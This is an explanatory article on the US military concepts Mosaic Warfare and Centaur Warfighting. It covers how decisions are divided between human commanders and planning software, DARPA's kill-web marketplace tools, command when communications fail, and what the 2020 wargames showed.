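# Mosaic Warfare and Centaur Warfighting: how military concepts divide decisions between people and AI

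## Where the two concepts come from and the terms they use

Mosaic Warfare and Centaur Warfighting are two American concepts for dividing military decisions between people and software. Mosaic Warfare comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US armed forces. The term Centaur Warfighting comes from Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

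*DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) gives roughly this simple example of mosaic warfare in a ground battle. A robot drives ahead of the main force, spots an enemy tank and sends back the tank's coordinates. A launcher far to the rear, which cannot see the tank, fires on it. If the enemy knocks out the launcher, the commander uses another weapon that can work with the same coordinates. Tom Burns, who had just retired from running the DARPA office behind the concept, acknowledged in the article that this sounds easy but said the Army could not yet do it, because its systems had no way to pass each other that kind of information.

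An example of the second concept, Centaur Warfighting, is a fighter pilot with four unmanned wingmen. The pilot gives each wingman a job, such as searching a sector, and the aircraft fly themselves. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, describing this arrangement to reporters in November 2015.

Mosaic Warfare is a concept for a force of many small crewed and uncrewed units that a commander combines for one task and recombines for the next. People decide what the force is to do, and software called the "control system" works out which units should do it and how. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, call this "human command and machine control". They suggest that one frigate and several unmanned vessels could replace a group of three destroyers. DARPA sponsored their study and Patt helped invent the concept, so it is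 best read as an advocate's account. Centaur Warfighting is a narrower concept. It means a team in which a human leads and a machine supplies speed, precision and data handling. The name comes from a form of chess in which people and programs play on the same side.

### Command, control and the levels of war

Soldiers usually say "command and control" as a single phrase, but the two words need separate definitions here. Command means deciding what to achieve, in what order and at what risk. Control means directing particular units to achieve it. An officer who orders "blind that coastal radar before dawn, and accept the loss of three drones" is exercising command, and whoever then picks the drones, the route and the jamming frequencies is exercising control. In Mosaic Warfare, software does most of the controlling. In wargames described in the online defence journal War on the Rocks, people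 set the objectives and the level of risk, and a machine controller turned these into options. Scharre makes a similar distinction. In an essay for the same journal, he expected people to stay in command, "but at the mission level rather than manually performing every task".

Military writers also sort decisions by level. At the tactical level, a pilot, ship's captain or platoon leader acts within seconds or hours in a single fight. At the operational level, a commander arranges many fights and movements into a campaign that spans a region and lasts weeks or months. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior officers decide what a war is for and what it is worth. The centaur idea started near the tactical level, but Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applies it to senior staffs who plan with AI. The levels matter because people need time and information to check AI's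 work. A campaign staff may have days to examine a plan closely, while a pilot under fire has only a display and a few seconds.

### Kill chains and decision cycles

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Armed forces differ in how many steps they count, but the steps all come under sensing, deciding and acting. A destroyer does all three with its own radar, crew and missiles, so an enemy who sinks it removes the whole chain.

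Patt's idea was to separate the three, so that every sensor could feed every decision-maker and every decision-maker could call on every weapon. Ten self-contained ships provide ten kill chains, while ten sensors, ten decision points and ten weapons that can all connect provide up to 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. Range, jamming and mismatched equipment rule out many of these combinations, but the calculation shows why Patt, in Magnuson's article, spoke of "thousands upon thousands of connections". Such a set of possible chains is called a kill web. Breaking Defense (2019) compared the resulting battle plan to a LEGO spaceship that a child builds from a drawer of jumbled pieces, without a kit or blueprint.

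A commander also repeatedly senses, decides and acts. American officers know this cycle in a four-step version, the observe-orient-decide-act cycle or OODA loop, which the Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. The extra step, "orient", means making sense of the observations before choosing. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

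AI can enter at any of the four steps, and a person who keeps the third may rely on a machine for the first two. Work's best example of a machine helping a human decide was the F-35 fighter, which he called a flying sensor computer that gathers data, analyses it and shows the result on the pilot's helmet (Department of Defense, *Reagan Defense Forum*, 2015). The pilot decides, but from a picture produced by software. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted it as meaningful control when a pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. Their conditions for such control were that the operator makes an informed, conscious decision, knows enough to judge whether the strike is lawful, and is properly trained on a weapon that its makers have tested.

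### Autonomy and the loop

Horowitz and Scharre use "autonomy" to mean programming a machine to perform tasks that a human would ordinarily perform. A machine can therefore be autonomous in some tasks and not others. For example, a drone may steer itself but be unable to fire without an order.

People in this field use the term "loop" to describe human control over the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve the action or step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) loosely matches these terms to the Pentagon's own. A semi-autonomous weapon, which can engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, roughly corresponds to having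 a human in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is close to having a human on the loop.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. This causes a good deal of confusion because the definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. The Pentagon's directive on the subject, number 3000.09, also did not require a human in the loop. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted before the 2023 update, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that the phrase never appeared in Defense Department policy. These definitions may change again, since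 a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review the directive.

The same machine can also fall into different categories depending on how an army uses it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop.

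In one example, Work imagined ordering a drone wingman to scan a sector and launch a weapon if it received no friendly identification signal. The pilot leads the team, as in any centaur, but the drone picks the target and fires. A pilot who cannot call it off in time is out of the loop for that shot. Calling a team a centaur therefore identifies who gives the orders, but not how closely the human checks each action.

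### The Third Offset Strategy

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work brought the centaur idea into US policy as part of an offset strategy, a plan for deterring a strong opponent without matching the size of its forces. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015) describes two earlier offset strategies. In the 1950s, the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to counter larger Soviet armies. From the 1970s, it turned to conventional weapons accurate enough to do a similar job. Work argued that by 2015 Russia and China were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided weapons, and that the US advantage was running out.

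Chuck Hagel, as secretary of defense, had announced a third offset in late 2014. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in California a year later Work explained its "big idea", human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, and listed five building blocks:

- learning machines that respond to attacks too fast for people
- machines that help people make better decisions
- equipment such as wearable electronics that assists the individual soldier
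- crewed and unmanned systems that fight together
- autonomous weapons

Work did not use the word "centaur" in that talk, but two days later Scharre (2015) wrote in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, a short note to the press, that people also called such teaming "centaur warfighting". The two men knew each other's thinking well, since Scharre was running a CNAS programme that Work had founded. Scharre set out the full argument in a law journal in 2016.

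Two of the five blocks, the first and the last, are hard to describe as centaurs. Work's example of the first was a missile arriving at Mach 6, about two kilometres per second. Breaking Defense remarked at the time that this leaves no time for a human to intervene. The policy that brought the centaur concept into the Pentagon therefore allowed from the beginning for machines that act alone.

### DARPA's announcement and the break with network-centric warfare

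DARPA's Strategic Technology Office presented mosaic warfare in August 2017. *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017) starts from the same worry as Work's, that other countries could now buy comparable satellites, stealth and precision weapons, often on the commercial market. Meanwhile, a new American system could take decades to build and be obsolete on delivery. Burns and Patt, then the office's director and deputy director, proposed to get an advantage from complexity instead. They wanted cheaper units that the military could accept losing, linked in so many ways that an enemy could not predict what was coming. Burns called the result "effects webs" rather than a chain because he saw the effects as nonlinear. The effects do not have to be strikes, and one of DARPA's examples was an operation to counter false information.

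The Pentagon had tried linking systems before. In the older "system of systems" approach, either a single contractor designed a fixed arrangement or everybody had to adopt a common technical standard. Patt complained that standards are slow and costly to develop, and that someone always has a new idea once everybody has settled on one. He wanted tools that would build each connection when a force needed it.

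All of this concerned equipment and the links between it. Burns and Patt promised "highly autonomous" systems but did not specify which decisions a person would keep. A year later, Magnuson described a commander who picks and positions units like a football coach. The 2020 study by Clark and colleagues added the explicit division between human command and machine control, and the contrast with network-centric warfare.

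Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka had set out network-centric warfare in 1998, in a journal of the US Naval Institute. On Clark and colleagues' reading, it relies on a theatre commander who can see across a wide area and talk to every unit in it. Against an enemy who jams radios and attacks sensors, they argue, no such commander will exist. Efforts to build a network good enough to support one have failed, in their view, partly because such a network may be unachievable and unaffordable. (This is a rival's description of the older idea, and its supporters might well dispute parts of it.)

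Clark and colleagues let command follow whatever communications survive, so each commander directs the forces he or she can currently reach, instead of fixing who commands whom and then building a network to suit. They call this context-centric C3 (command, control and communications). It can leave a junior officer in charge of a scattered group of ships and drones with no planning staff. They fear that such an officer would decide badly or fall back on habits an enemy can predict, so they want software to do the staff's work.

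### What each concept decides, and when the machine is in charge

Mosaic Warfare is about what units a country should buy and how a commander should combine them. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) describes it as a proposal for "a force design and C2 process", where C2 means command and control. Centaur Warfighting is a principle for dividing work within a team, which can be a pilot and an aircraft or a general and a planning program. It does not cover what forces a country should buy.

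A military can therefore adopt both concepts. Clark and colleagues imagine a strike fighter that directs a group of missiles and sensor drones. The fighter is part of a mosaic, and with a pilot in the cockpit it is also a centaur. A commander working through the control system forms another centaur at a higher level of command.

Both concepts differ from machine-supervised arrangements, in which a machine sets or assigns tasks and checks that they get done. In one form, the machine directs people. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, call such teams minotaurs, after the monster with a bull's head on a human body, and expect them to appear in key areas of future wars. In the other form, the machine directs other machines without human involvement. For example, software might monitor an air-defence network and send interceptor drones at whatever it classifies as hostile.

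Terms such as "human in the loop" work for the second form but are misleading for the first. When software tells soldiers where to go and what to shoot, there is a human in the loop for every shot because a soldier still pulls the trigger, but no human is leading.

Mosaic Warfare comes close to putting machines in command of people, because its control system proposes tasks for crewed ships and infantry squads as well as for drones. A human commander stays in charge by setting the tasks beforehand and reviewing the plan afterwards. If the commander accepts whatever the system proposes, the crews and squads are in effect taking orders from software.

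## How Mosaic Warfare combines units and divides decisions

Mosaic Warfare assigns control to software mainly because the force has so many parts. A small staff can plan for three destroyers, but forty drones, radars and launchers, most of which can work with most of the others, allow more possible plans than any staff could review.

### From self-contained platforms to a mosaic

Clark and colleagues trace four designs, each more flexible than the last. The oldest is the self-contained platform, such as a fighter, which can keep fighting if an enemy jams its radio. In a fixed system of systems, one unit finds the target and another fires, using a link engineers designed in advance, so the shooter can hit targets its own sensors cannot detect. A kill web has many such links, and planners choose among them before a mission. A mosaic force can also change the combination of units during the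 mission. For example, a drone that began as a sensor might become a decoy or a radio relay.

In Magnuson's article, Burns compared today's weapons to jigsaw puzzle pieces because engineers design each one to fit one place in one picture. Patt's example of a fixed system was Assault Breaker, an American plan to stop Soviet tank armies with airborne sensors and missiles that worked together. He called it "very brittle" because linking one system to another took years of engineering.

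The looser design is meant to spoil an enemy's preparations. Suppose an enemy has bought ballistic missiles that can hit aircraft carriers, and relies on them to keep carrier aircraft out of range. A mosaic force could instead attack with drones and with missiles from submarines and unmanned vessels. The enemy would then have to pay for defences against all of these or leave some of them uncovered. Clark and colleagues target the "orient" step of the enemy's decision cycle, where the enemy can see the units but cannot tell what they are about to do together. They do not expect to hide the force, because satellites and other sensors are now too common.

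Small units have drawbacks. They carry little fuel, often have no crew to repair them, and lack room for a commander and staff. Larger ships and aircraft have to bring them to the fight. Predictability is also sometimes an advantage. A destroyer off a threatened coast reassures an ally because its role is well known. An opponent might mistake a scattered group of drones with no clear purpose for preparation for an attack, or for weakness.

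For these reasons, the 2020 study keeps most of the existing force. For wargames set in about 2035, it projected US weapons purchases of about $2.3 trillion from 2019 and took a tenth of that, roughly $200 billion. After allowing for support equipment and for programmes the Pentagon could not easily cut, it spent about $100 billion on mosaic units. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark points to American special operations forces as an existing model, since they consist mostly of small specialised units supported by a few large platforms. He adds that training and planning for the whole military in this way would cost too much and take too long. Ordinary units would need a cheaper way to work in unfamiliar combinations, and Mosaic Warfare relies on software for much of this.

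### Why the options outrun a human staff

Linking units multiplies the number of possible kill chains. In a hypothetical example, three self-contained fighters provide three kill chains, one each, while a force with 6 sensors, 3 decision points and 8 weapons that can all link to each other provides 6 × 3 × 8 = 144. Clark and colleagues scored the complexity of forces in their wargames in much the same way, by counting the possible chains and taking the natural logarithm. On that scale, the three fighters score about 1.1 and the linked force about 5.0.

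The same arithmetic shows how losses affect the force. Shooting down one of the three fighters removes a third of the chains. Destroying one of the six sensors leaves 5 × 3 × 8 = 120 chains, a loss of a sixth, but destroying one of the three decision points leaves 96, a loss of a third. A mosaic with many drones and few people able to command them is therefore still fragile. This is an argument for spreading command posts through the force, as the 2020 study proposes.

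Some of these 144 chains would not work in practice, but the count also covers only one target. Suppose the commander has three targets to attack at once. Each attack needs its own sensor and weapon, but the attacks can share a decision point. The first attack can use any of 144 chains. With one sensor and one weapon already in use, the second has 5 × 3 × 7 = 105, and the third has 4 × 3 × 6 = 72. Multiplying these gives 1,088,640 plans. A staff that checked one plan every second without stopping would need more than twelve days to get through them all.

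In practice, planners discard nearly all the options without looking at them and keep the few that fit doctrine and their experience. This worries Clark, who argues that a staff in a hurry will fall back on habits that an enemy can study. He made the point about Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. In his view, JADC2 had concentrated on the connections, which give a commander more units to choose from but don't help the commander choose faster.

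The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because a planner's shortcuts also rule out many bad plans. Software is an improvement only if it sorts good plans from bad ones at least as well as an experienced officer does.

### The command process step by step

In the 2020 study, the commander first forms an overall plan from superiors' instructions and his or her own idea of how to win. In Clark's example, the commander opens with many simultaneous probes and feints to overload the enemy's decision-making, uses what they reveal to concentrate an attack on the main targets, and finishes with unexpected moves against whatever remains. Clark wants software to help the commander think through such a sequence, but the commander still decides the strategy.

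The commander then turns the plan into task orders and enters them through a computer. Each order states the task, its place and timing, its priority and the risk the commander will accept. The commander also enters an estimate of how large and how effective the enemy force is. The software's predictions depend on this estimate, so if it is too low, every plan will look safer than it is.

Next the control system works out which units it can reach, and the commander picks the ones it may use. The commander can leave a unit off this list to hold it in reserve or because it is too valuable to risk.

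The control system queries the chosen units, and each one replies with a "bid", which contains data such as its position, speed, condition and chance of success. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app, which matches a passenger with the driver who has a suitable car and can arrive soonest. The control system then simulates different ways of doing the tasks and proposes one or more courses of action.

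Simulations have to be fast, since a detailed model that takes several minutes to run can't inform a decision due in seconds. The study suggests speeding them up with machine-learning models that use data from earlier operations to predict how a new plan will turn out. Developers of facial recognition can train their models on huge libraries of labelled photographs, but there are only a few examples of jamming an enemy's air-defence radar, and some of those may come from imitation radars. The control system's predictions may therefore be weakest in the kind of war Mosaic Warfare is designed for, against a well-armed opponent whom US forces have never fought.

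The commander and staff review the proposals against their strategy and their superiors' guidance. If they reject them all, they change the task orders and run the system again. In the study's wargames, commanders had to do this because the rules did not let them write their own plans. The designers wanted to stop them from returning to familiar tactics. But the rule also means that a commander who likes a plan except for one badly chosen unit cannot swap that unit for another, and has to reword the order or withdraw the unit, then run the system again. Meanwhile, units move, lose contact or come under fire. The authors concede that repeated runs could reduce the speed that the concept promises.

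Once the commander accepts a course of action, the units receive their orders and carry them out without further direction. If jamming cuts them off from each other, they rely on their own sensors and on predictions of what the other units are doing. They report when they finish, when they find they cannot, or when something happens that the commander told them in advance to watch for, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy unit.

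### How the auction turns priorities into a plan

In the wargame version, the control system took the tasks in order of priority and gave each one to the best bidder among the units still free. A simple invented case shows how much the result depends on that order. Task A is to jam a coastal radar and task B is to sink a patrol boat. Two units, X and Y, are available, and each can do only one task. Their chances of success are:

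| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit X | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit Y | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the commander ranks A first, X wins it with the better bid and Y has to take B. The chance that both tasks succeed is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the commander ranks B first, X wins B and Y takes A, and the chance that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second plan more than doubles the chance of complete success and lowers the chance of jamming the radar only from 0.9 to 0.8. (Both figures assume that the two tasks succeed or fail independently. A storm that hampers both units would change them.)

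The first plan can still be better if the two tasks are useful separately. If jamming the radar is worth *a* and sinking the boat is worth *b*, the first plan has an expected value of 0.9*a* + 0.3*b* and the second has an expected value of 0.8*a* + 0.8*b*. The first is higher only if *a* is more than five times *b*. A commander who only ranks jamming the radar above sinking the boat has not given the software enough information to choose, because the second plan is better if jamming is worth twice as much and the first is better if it is worth ten times as much.

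One remedy is for the software to compare whole plans instead of filling one task at a time. Clark and colleagues write that a control system could "exhaustively assess combinations" of units and tactics, which no human staff could do. This is trivial for two units and two tasks, and a computer could also check the million plans in the earlier example. But each extra task multiplies the number of plans, so a large force would probably need a shortcut. One option is an auction in priority order, though how well it works depends on how well the commander has set the priorities.

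The commander can also shape the outcome by setting risk limits. Suppose the order for task B requires at least an even chance of success. Y's bid of 0.3 is then too low, and if X has already gone to the radar, task B has no unit. A commander who sees this can put B first and run the auction again. To do so sensibly, the commander has to know why the two tasks matter. For example, if the patrol boat can warn the whole coast, jamming the radar alone may achieve very little.

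The best plan for a single task may also be wrong for a campaign. A study from the Hudson Institute, the Washington think tank where Clark and Patt became senior fellows, contrasts two styles of planning. In the first, planners commit early to the course of action most likely to succeed and release the other units for other work. In the second, they try to keep several courses of action open for as long as they can, even if this is less efficient. Clark and colleagues also argue that a plan with a lower predicted chance of success may do better in practice because the enemy does not expect it. A commander who always takes the plan with the highest predicted chance of success gives up both flexibility and surprise.

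### DARPA's marketplace for weapons and sensors

DARPA built a tool along these lines under a programme called Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK). According to the agency's programme page, *ACK*, mission commanders have little or no view of which units other parts of the military could lend them. The owners of those units also have their own missions, and it is hard to judge how a loan would affect them. Once offers come in, someone has to compare them quickly.

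The programme adapted methods from electronic commerce, with commanders as buyers and the owners of sensors and weapons as sellers in a "Capability Marketplace". In C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020), Tim Grayson, who succeeded Burns at DARPA, said the tool would look for a "good enough" option, which is a more modest aim than comparing every combination.

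In a live US Air Force exercise in late summer 2020, an air commander used ACK against incoming cruise missiles. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, said in DARPA's press release *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) that the software analysed thousands of options and recommended which units to use and a "play", a ready-made scheme for using them. After the commander chose, ACK passed the play to two other programs, and automated messages then scrambled fighters and cued the interception. A second DARPA tool translated between systems that could not otherwise exchange data. The press release is promotional and gives no figures for how good the recommendations were or how long the commander took to choose.

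In the exercise, the human made a choice at a single point, after the recommendation and before the launch. Clark and colleagues expected human staff to send out the orders at first and the control system to take over later. Software already sent them in the exercise, which took place in the same year as their study.

Later work on ACK dealt with changing plans during a mission. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work* describes a $6.5 million contract for software that the defence company BAE Systems had developed with Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software. The company says the software tracked the progress of planned tasks in a live exercise and updated the plans in real time.

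Some weapons and sensors are secret even from other parts of the US military, so DARPA wanted their owners to be able to offer an effect in the marketplace, such as a blinded radar, without disclosing how they would produce it. This may encourage more owners to take part, but it makes the commander's review harder. A commander reviewing a plan without knowing the method behind each effect cannot judge whether that method will work, whether it puts others at risk or whether the enemy has seen it before.

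### Who commands when communications fail

When a commander can no longer reach every unit, context-centric C3 limits each commander to the forces within reach, and the control system splits a large force into cells, each under its own commander. It looks for groups whose members can stay in contact, and keeps each group small enough for one person to manage. It also keeps connected tasks together, because two commanders who cannot talk might pursue them with conflicting priorities. Neighbouring units can relay messages, so a unit does not need a direct link to its commander. While the links between cells are down, each cell's control system predicts what the other cells are doing. When the links return, the systems exchange data.

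The Hudson Institute study suggests giving command to the best-connected post that a qualified human occupies. If a relay drone were in contact with nine units, a lieutenant on a patrol boat with seven and a captain on a destroyer with five, the lieutenant would take command, because nobody is aboard the drone. The captain would take command instead if the navy considered lieutenants too junior to qualify, so much depends on how an armed force defines "qualified". A change in the enemy's jamming could also move command from one ship to another in the middle of a fight.

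Context-centric C3 also gives software a role that sounds more like command than control. When the control system draws the boundaries between cells, it divides units among human commanders. The commanders still choose which units to use, but only from those the software has assigned to them.

A junior officer who takes over a cell this way does the commander's full job, interpreting the last known wishes of headquarters, writing task orders and reviewing the proposals. American officers call it "mission command" when subordinates act on a superior's intent without waiting for detailed orders. Clark and Patt argue in *DoD’s JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command* that the US military treats it as a fallback for units that have lost contact and should make it the normal way of working. A distant headquarters has to choose several steps ahead in case the link fails, while an officer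 on the spot can wait and decide with fresher information. An enemy also finds it harder to prepare for the varied choices of many junior officers than for one central plan.

Clark and Patt doubt that software could build good plans from scratch at such short notice. They suggest starting from "playbooks", collections of courses of action from earlier operations and simulations, which an algorithm then adapts to the situation. According to the Hudson Institute study, an enemy could exploit an algorithm that learns from experience without supervision. The enemy could stage feints and let certain American moves succeed until the algorithm rates those moves highly, then defeat them when it matters. A person who knows the enemy's reputation for deception might ask why a success came so easily, but a lieutenant with no staff and little time may not.

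Much of the case for delegation does not depend on AI. In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a US Air Force major, argues that the Air Force should share information widely and let subordinate commanders decide. Galey uses the Battle of Britain as an example. Radar stations and ground observers fed one common picture of incoming German raids, while officers at local sector stations decided when to launch fighters and where to send them. Air Force doctrine already allows this through "distributed control", in which the senior air commander delegates specified powers to subordinates. Galey thinks the service uses it too little, partly because people at headquarters can now watch a fight almost live and are tempted to step in.

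Galey and Clark agree that central control will fail against an enemy who attacks communications. To help subordinates decide well, Galey relies on a shared understanding of the mission that everyone builds before the fighting starts, while Clark relies on planning software to keep an isolated junior officer from falling back on habit. The two remedies are compatible, and the auction example suggests that Clark's needs Galey's. Software can identify which unit is most likely to sink the patrol boat, but if nobody has explained what the operation is for, the lieutenant can only guess whether the boat matters more than the radar, and the software will act on that guess.

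Under distributed control, a senior officer decides beforehand who may make which decisions, whereas under context-centric C3 this depends on which radios are working at the time. An armed force could reconcile the two by deciding in advance which officers may take over a cell and what each may order.

### Where human command ends

Clark and colleagues limit Mosaic Warfare to narrow AI, which performs a particular function, in this case predicting how well different plans would carry out the commander's task orders. They exclude general AI, such as a control system that decides what tasks need doing, writes its own task orders and then approves the plan.

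The boundary is clear, but the labels are misleading, because a program does not need general intelligence to set its own tasks. A simple air-defence program with the rule "intercept anything fast that comes from the north" in effect issues itself a new task each time something appears on the radar. A control system stays inside the concept because of a rule that only people may write task orders and approve plans. An armed force could drop that rule without any advance in technology.

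Broad orders can also weaken the boundary without formally breaking it. A commander might order the force to destroy a particular missile launcher, or any launcher that appears in a certain valley before noon. In both cases a human gives the order and approves the plan. But under the broader order, software and uncrewed units could choose each target as it appears, and the commander might learn about the individual strikes only afterwards. How much a human decides therefore depends on how specific the order is, as well as on who gives it.

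Inside the boundary, the authors expect some of the work to pass from people to software as commanders gain confidence:

| Decision | At first | As trust grows |
|---|---|---|
| Aims, tasks, priorities and acceptable risk | Commander | Commander |
| Estimate of the enemy and choice of available units | Commander | Commander |
| Matching units and tactics to tasks | Control system proposes | Control system proposes |
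| Approving a course of action | Commander, after close scrutiny | Commander, more readily |
| Sending orders to units | Human staff | Control system |
| Managing tasks under way | People, with advice from the control system | Control system |

In the row on approval, the commander has the same formal power in both columns, but Clark and colleagues expect commanders to become more willing to accept recommendations once the software has a good record. That is reasonable if the record comes from situations like the present one. Success in exercises or against weak opponents is much poorer evidence of how the software would perform in a war with a major power. A commander who has stopped checking closely may also fail to notice that the situation has changed (a later section covers the limits of human review).

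To help commanders decide when to trust the system, the study calls for an explanation with each proposal, such as a diagram showing how the force would move, which units form the kill chain and which radio links the plan needs. Explanations matter more with machine learning, because people cannot easily trace a model's prediction back to the data behind it. A diagram lets a commander spot a plan that depends on a radio link the enemy is already jamming, but it does not show whether a predicted 80 per cent chance of success is accurate. The commander also needs to know how often such predictions have come true.

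Clark and Patt expect commanders in the field to act more independently of headquarters as their planning tools improve. Junior officers would then make more of the human decisions in a mosaic force, with less experience than senior officers and no staff to question what the software proposes.

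## What tests of Mosaic Warfare have shown

DARPA paid for or ran much of the published testing of Mosaic Warfare. The fullest test was three wargames that Clark and colleagues ran for their 2020 study. Teams with a mosaic force planned faster and attacked in more places at once than a team with a conventional force, and in the hardest game only the mosaic teams reached their objectives. But the two sides also differed in software and number of planners, so it is hard to tell which difference led to these results.

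### How the wargames worked

The designers set all three games in about 2035 and chose conflicts that were unlikely to grow into a large war. In the first, a US force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an attempted overthrow. In the second, the US force confronted a regional power that was attacking neighbouring US allies, and it also had side missions such as rescuing hostages. In the third and hardest, it attacked a network of radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. Enemy ships and submarines supported the network from the Indian Ocean.

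Two US teams played each scenario with forces of roughly equal overall capability. The traditional team had the force that current Pentagon plans would produce, and chose its own tactics and combinations of units. The mosaic team had a command cell, which set the strategy, and three planning cells, each with a third of the team's units. The planning cells wrote task orders and gave them to a stand-in for the control system, which offered three courses of action each turn. A turn covered two to six hours of simulated fighting.

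Referees ran the enemy from a script they could adjust, and a computer model worked out the results. The model was deterministic, so the same moves always gave the same result. This let the researchers rerun turns to see how other choices would have turned out, but it removed the accidents that upset plans in a real war.

In a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, Benjamin Jensen and John Paschkewitz, who managed the study for DARPA, described the stand-in for the control system as a mix of human experts and machine planning aids. Some of the advice that players accepted from "the machine" may therefore have been good because of the human experts.

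### What the mosaic teams did better

The wargames tested five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can trust the software's plans | Players accepted most plans quickly | Players had little information with which to judge them |
| A mosaic force is more complex and makes enemy decisions worse | Mosaic forces scored much higher for complexity | There was no live enemy commander |
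| Commanders can take more actions at once | Mosaic teams took more | The mosaic side had more planners |
| Commanders decide faster | Mosaic teams planned faster and more consistently | Only the mosaic side had planning software |
| Commanders can carry out their strategy better | Only mosaic teams reached their objectives in the third game | The game assumed that supply, communications and AI worked |

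The complexity score is the natural logarithm of the number of possible kill chains, as in the previous section. Doubling the sensors, decision points and weapons gives eight times as many chains and adds about 2.1 to the score. In the third game, three-quarters of the mosaic groups scored above a level that only a quarter of the traditional groups reached.

The mosaic side was almost bound to score higher on this measure, because dividing a force into more parts raises the number of chains. The score also counts identical units separately, so ten sensor drones, ten command posts and ten missile launchers score 6.9 whether the drones are ten different designs or ten copies of one. An enemy who can jam one copy can probably jam them all, so a high score does not necessarily mean the enemy is confused.

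The third game gives stronger evidence because both sides started with the same strategy of attacking throughout the western Indian Ocean at once. The mosaic teams spread their units over many tasks, accepting worse odds and higher losses on each. They then concentrated on the main missile sites before spreading out again to stop the enemy from recovering. The traditional team lost expensive ships and aircraft in its opening attacks and had to attack its remaining targets one at a time. The mosaic teams reached their objectives after two of the game's three phases, while the traditional team was still attacking missile launchers in the third.

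The mosaic team lost more units than the traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much. That figure covers only the equipment lost, not the cost of bringing the small units to the fight and supplying them.

### Separating the software from the force

The wargames did not include a traditional force with planning software or a mosaic force without it, so they could not show how much each part of the concept contributed. Clark and colleagues accept that the traditional team might have planned faster with a tool that predicted how a group of units would perform, although it would still have had to put the groups together by hand. Players regarded the control system's plans as "85 percent solutions", and spent their time adjusting them instead of starting from nothing. This suggests that the software accounts for much of the gain in speed, and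 a force might get some of that gain without buying new drones.

The mosaic side also had more people. The researchers wanted more participants to try the new process, and they acknowledge that a bigger team could have considered more tasks, though the smaller traditional team may have had an easier time agreeing. Splitting the planners into cells could matter even more than their number. Suppose any group of planners needs half an hour to plan four actions. Three cells working in parallel would plan twelve actions in the time a single team planned four, even without help from software.

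The gap in simultaneous actions narrowed in the third game. Players returning to the traditional team concentrated on the overall plan and left the tactics to the crews of their ships and aircraft. An armed force could do the same without buying anything. But once the team began losing units, it had to plan tactics more carefully, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan a sixth. Delegation seems to have helped most while the fight was going well, whereas advocates of Mosaic Warfare want software that still plans quickly when the fight is going badly.

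### Whether the players checked the plans

Clark and colleagues count the players' quick acceptance of most plans as evidence that commanders can learn to trust the control system. Players could change their estimate of the enemy's strength, the priority of a task, the amount of reconnaissance or their preference for crewed units, and see how the plans changed, which is a sensible way to learn how a tool behaves. But Clark and colleagues concede that players tended to accept the proposed units and tactics "without significant question or analysis", which they attribute to the simplified game. The behaviour that supports the first hypothesis may therefore also be a sign of weak review. A later section covers research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

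Players wanted more explanation when a plan looked strange. They asked how the units would work together and why each was included, but the stand-in could not give that much detail. They especially wanted to know how much each unit mattered, because a commander who does not know this may remove a unit that looks unnecessary and ruin the attack.

The teams had a single number for each plan, called a figure of merit, which combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the commander's criteria. According to the report on the games, this number was not a true measure of the force's capability, but teams focused on it when choosing among the three plans. A person who simply picks the highest of three numbers adds nothing at that step, since software can do the same. In these games, people contributed mostly by setting the strategy, dividing up the missions and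 wording the task orders.

Players were also encouraged to accept a plan because they could not write their own, and rejecting all three meant running the system again. A fairer test of review would hide a serious fault in some of the plans, such as a launcher out of range of its target, and record how often players caught it. This would show whether commanders accept plans regardless of their quality.

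### Games against live opponents

In the games run by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank, the enemy followed a script, so the games could not show whether complexity harms an enemy's decisions. The referees sometimes changed the enemy's plan in response to the mosaic teams, but CSBA does not attribute those changes to complexity and recommends using a live opponent in future games.

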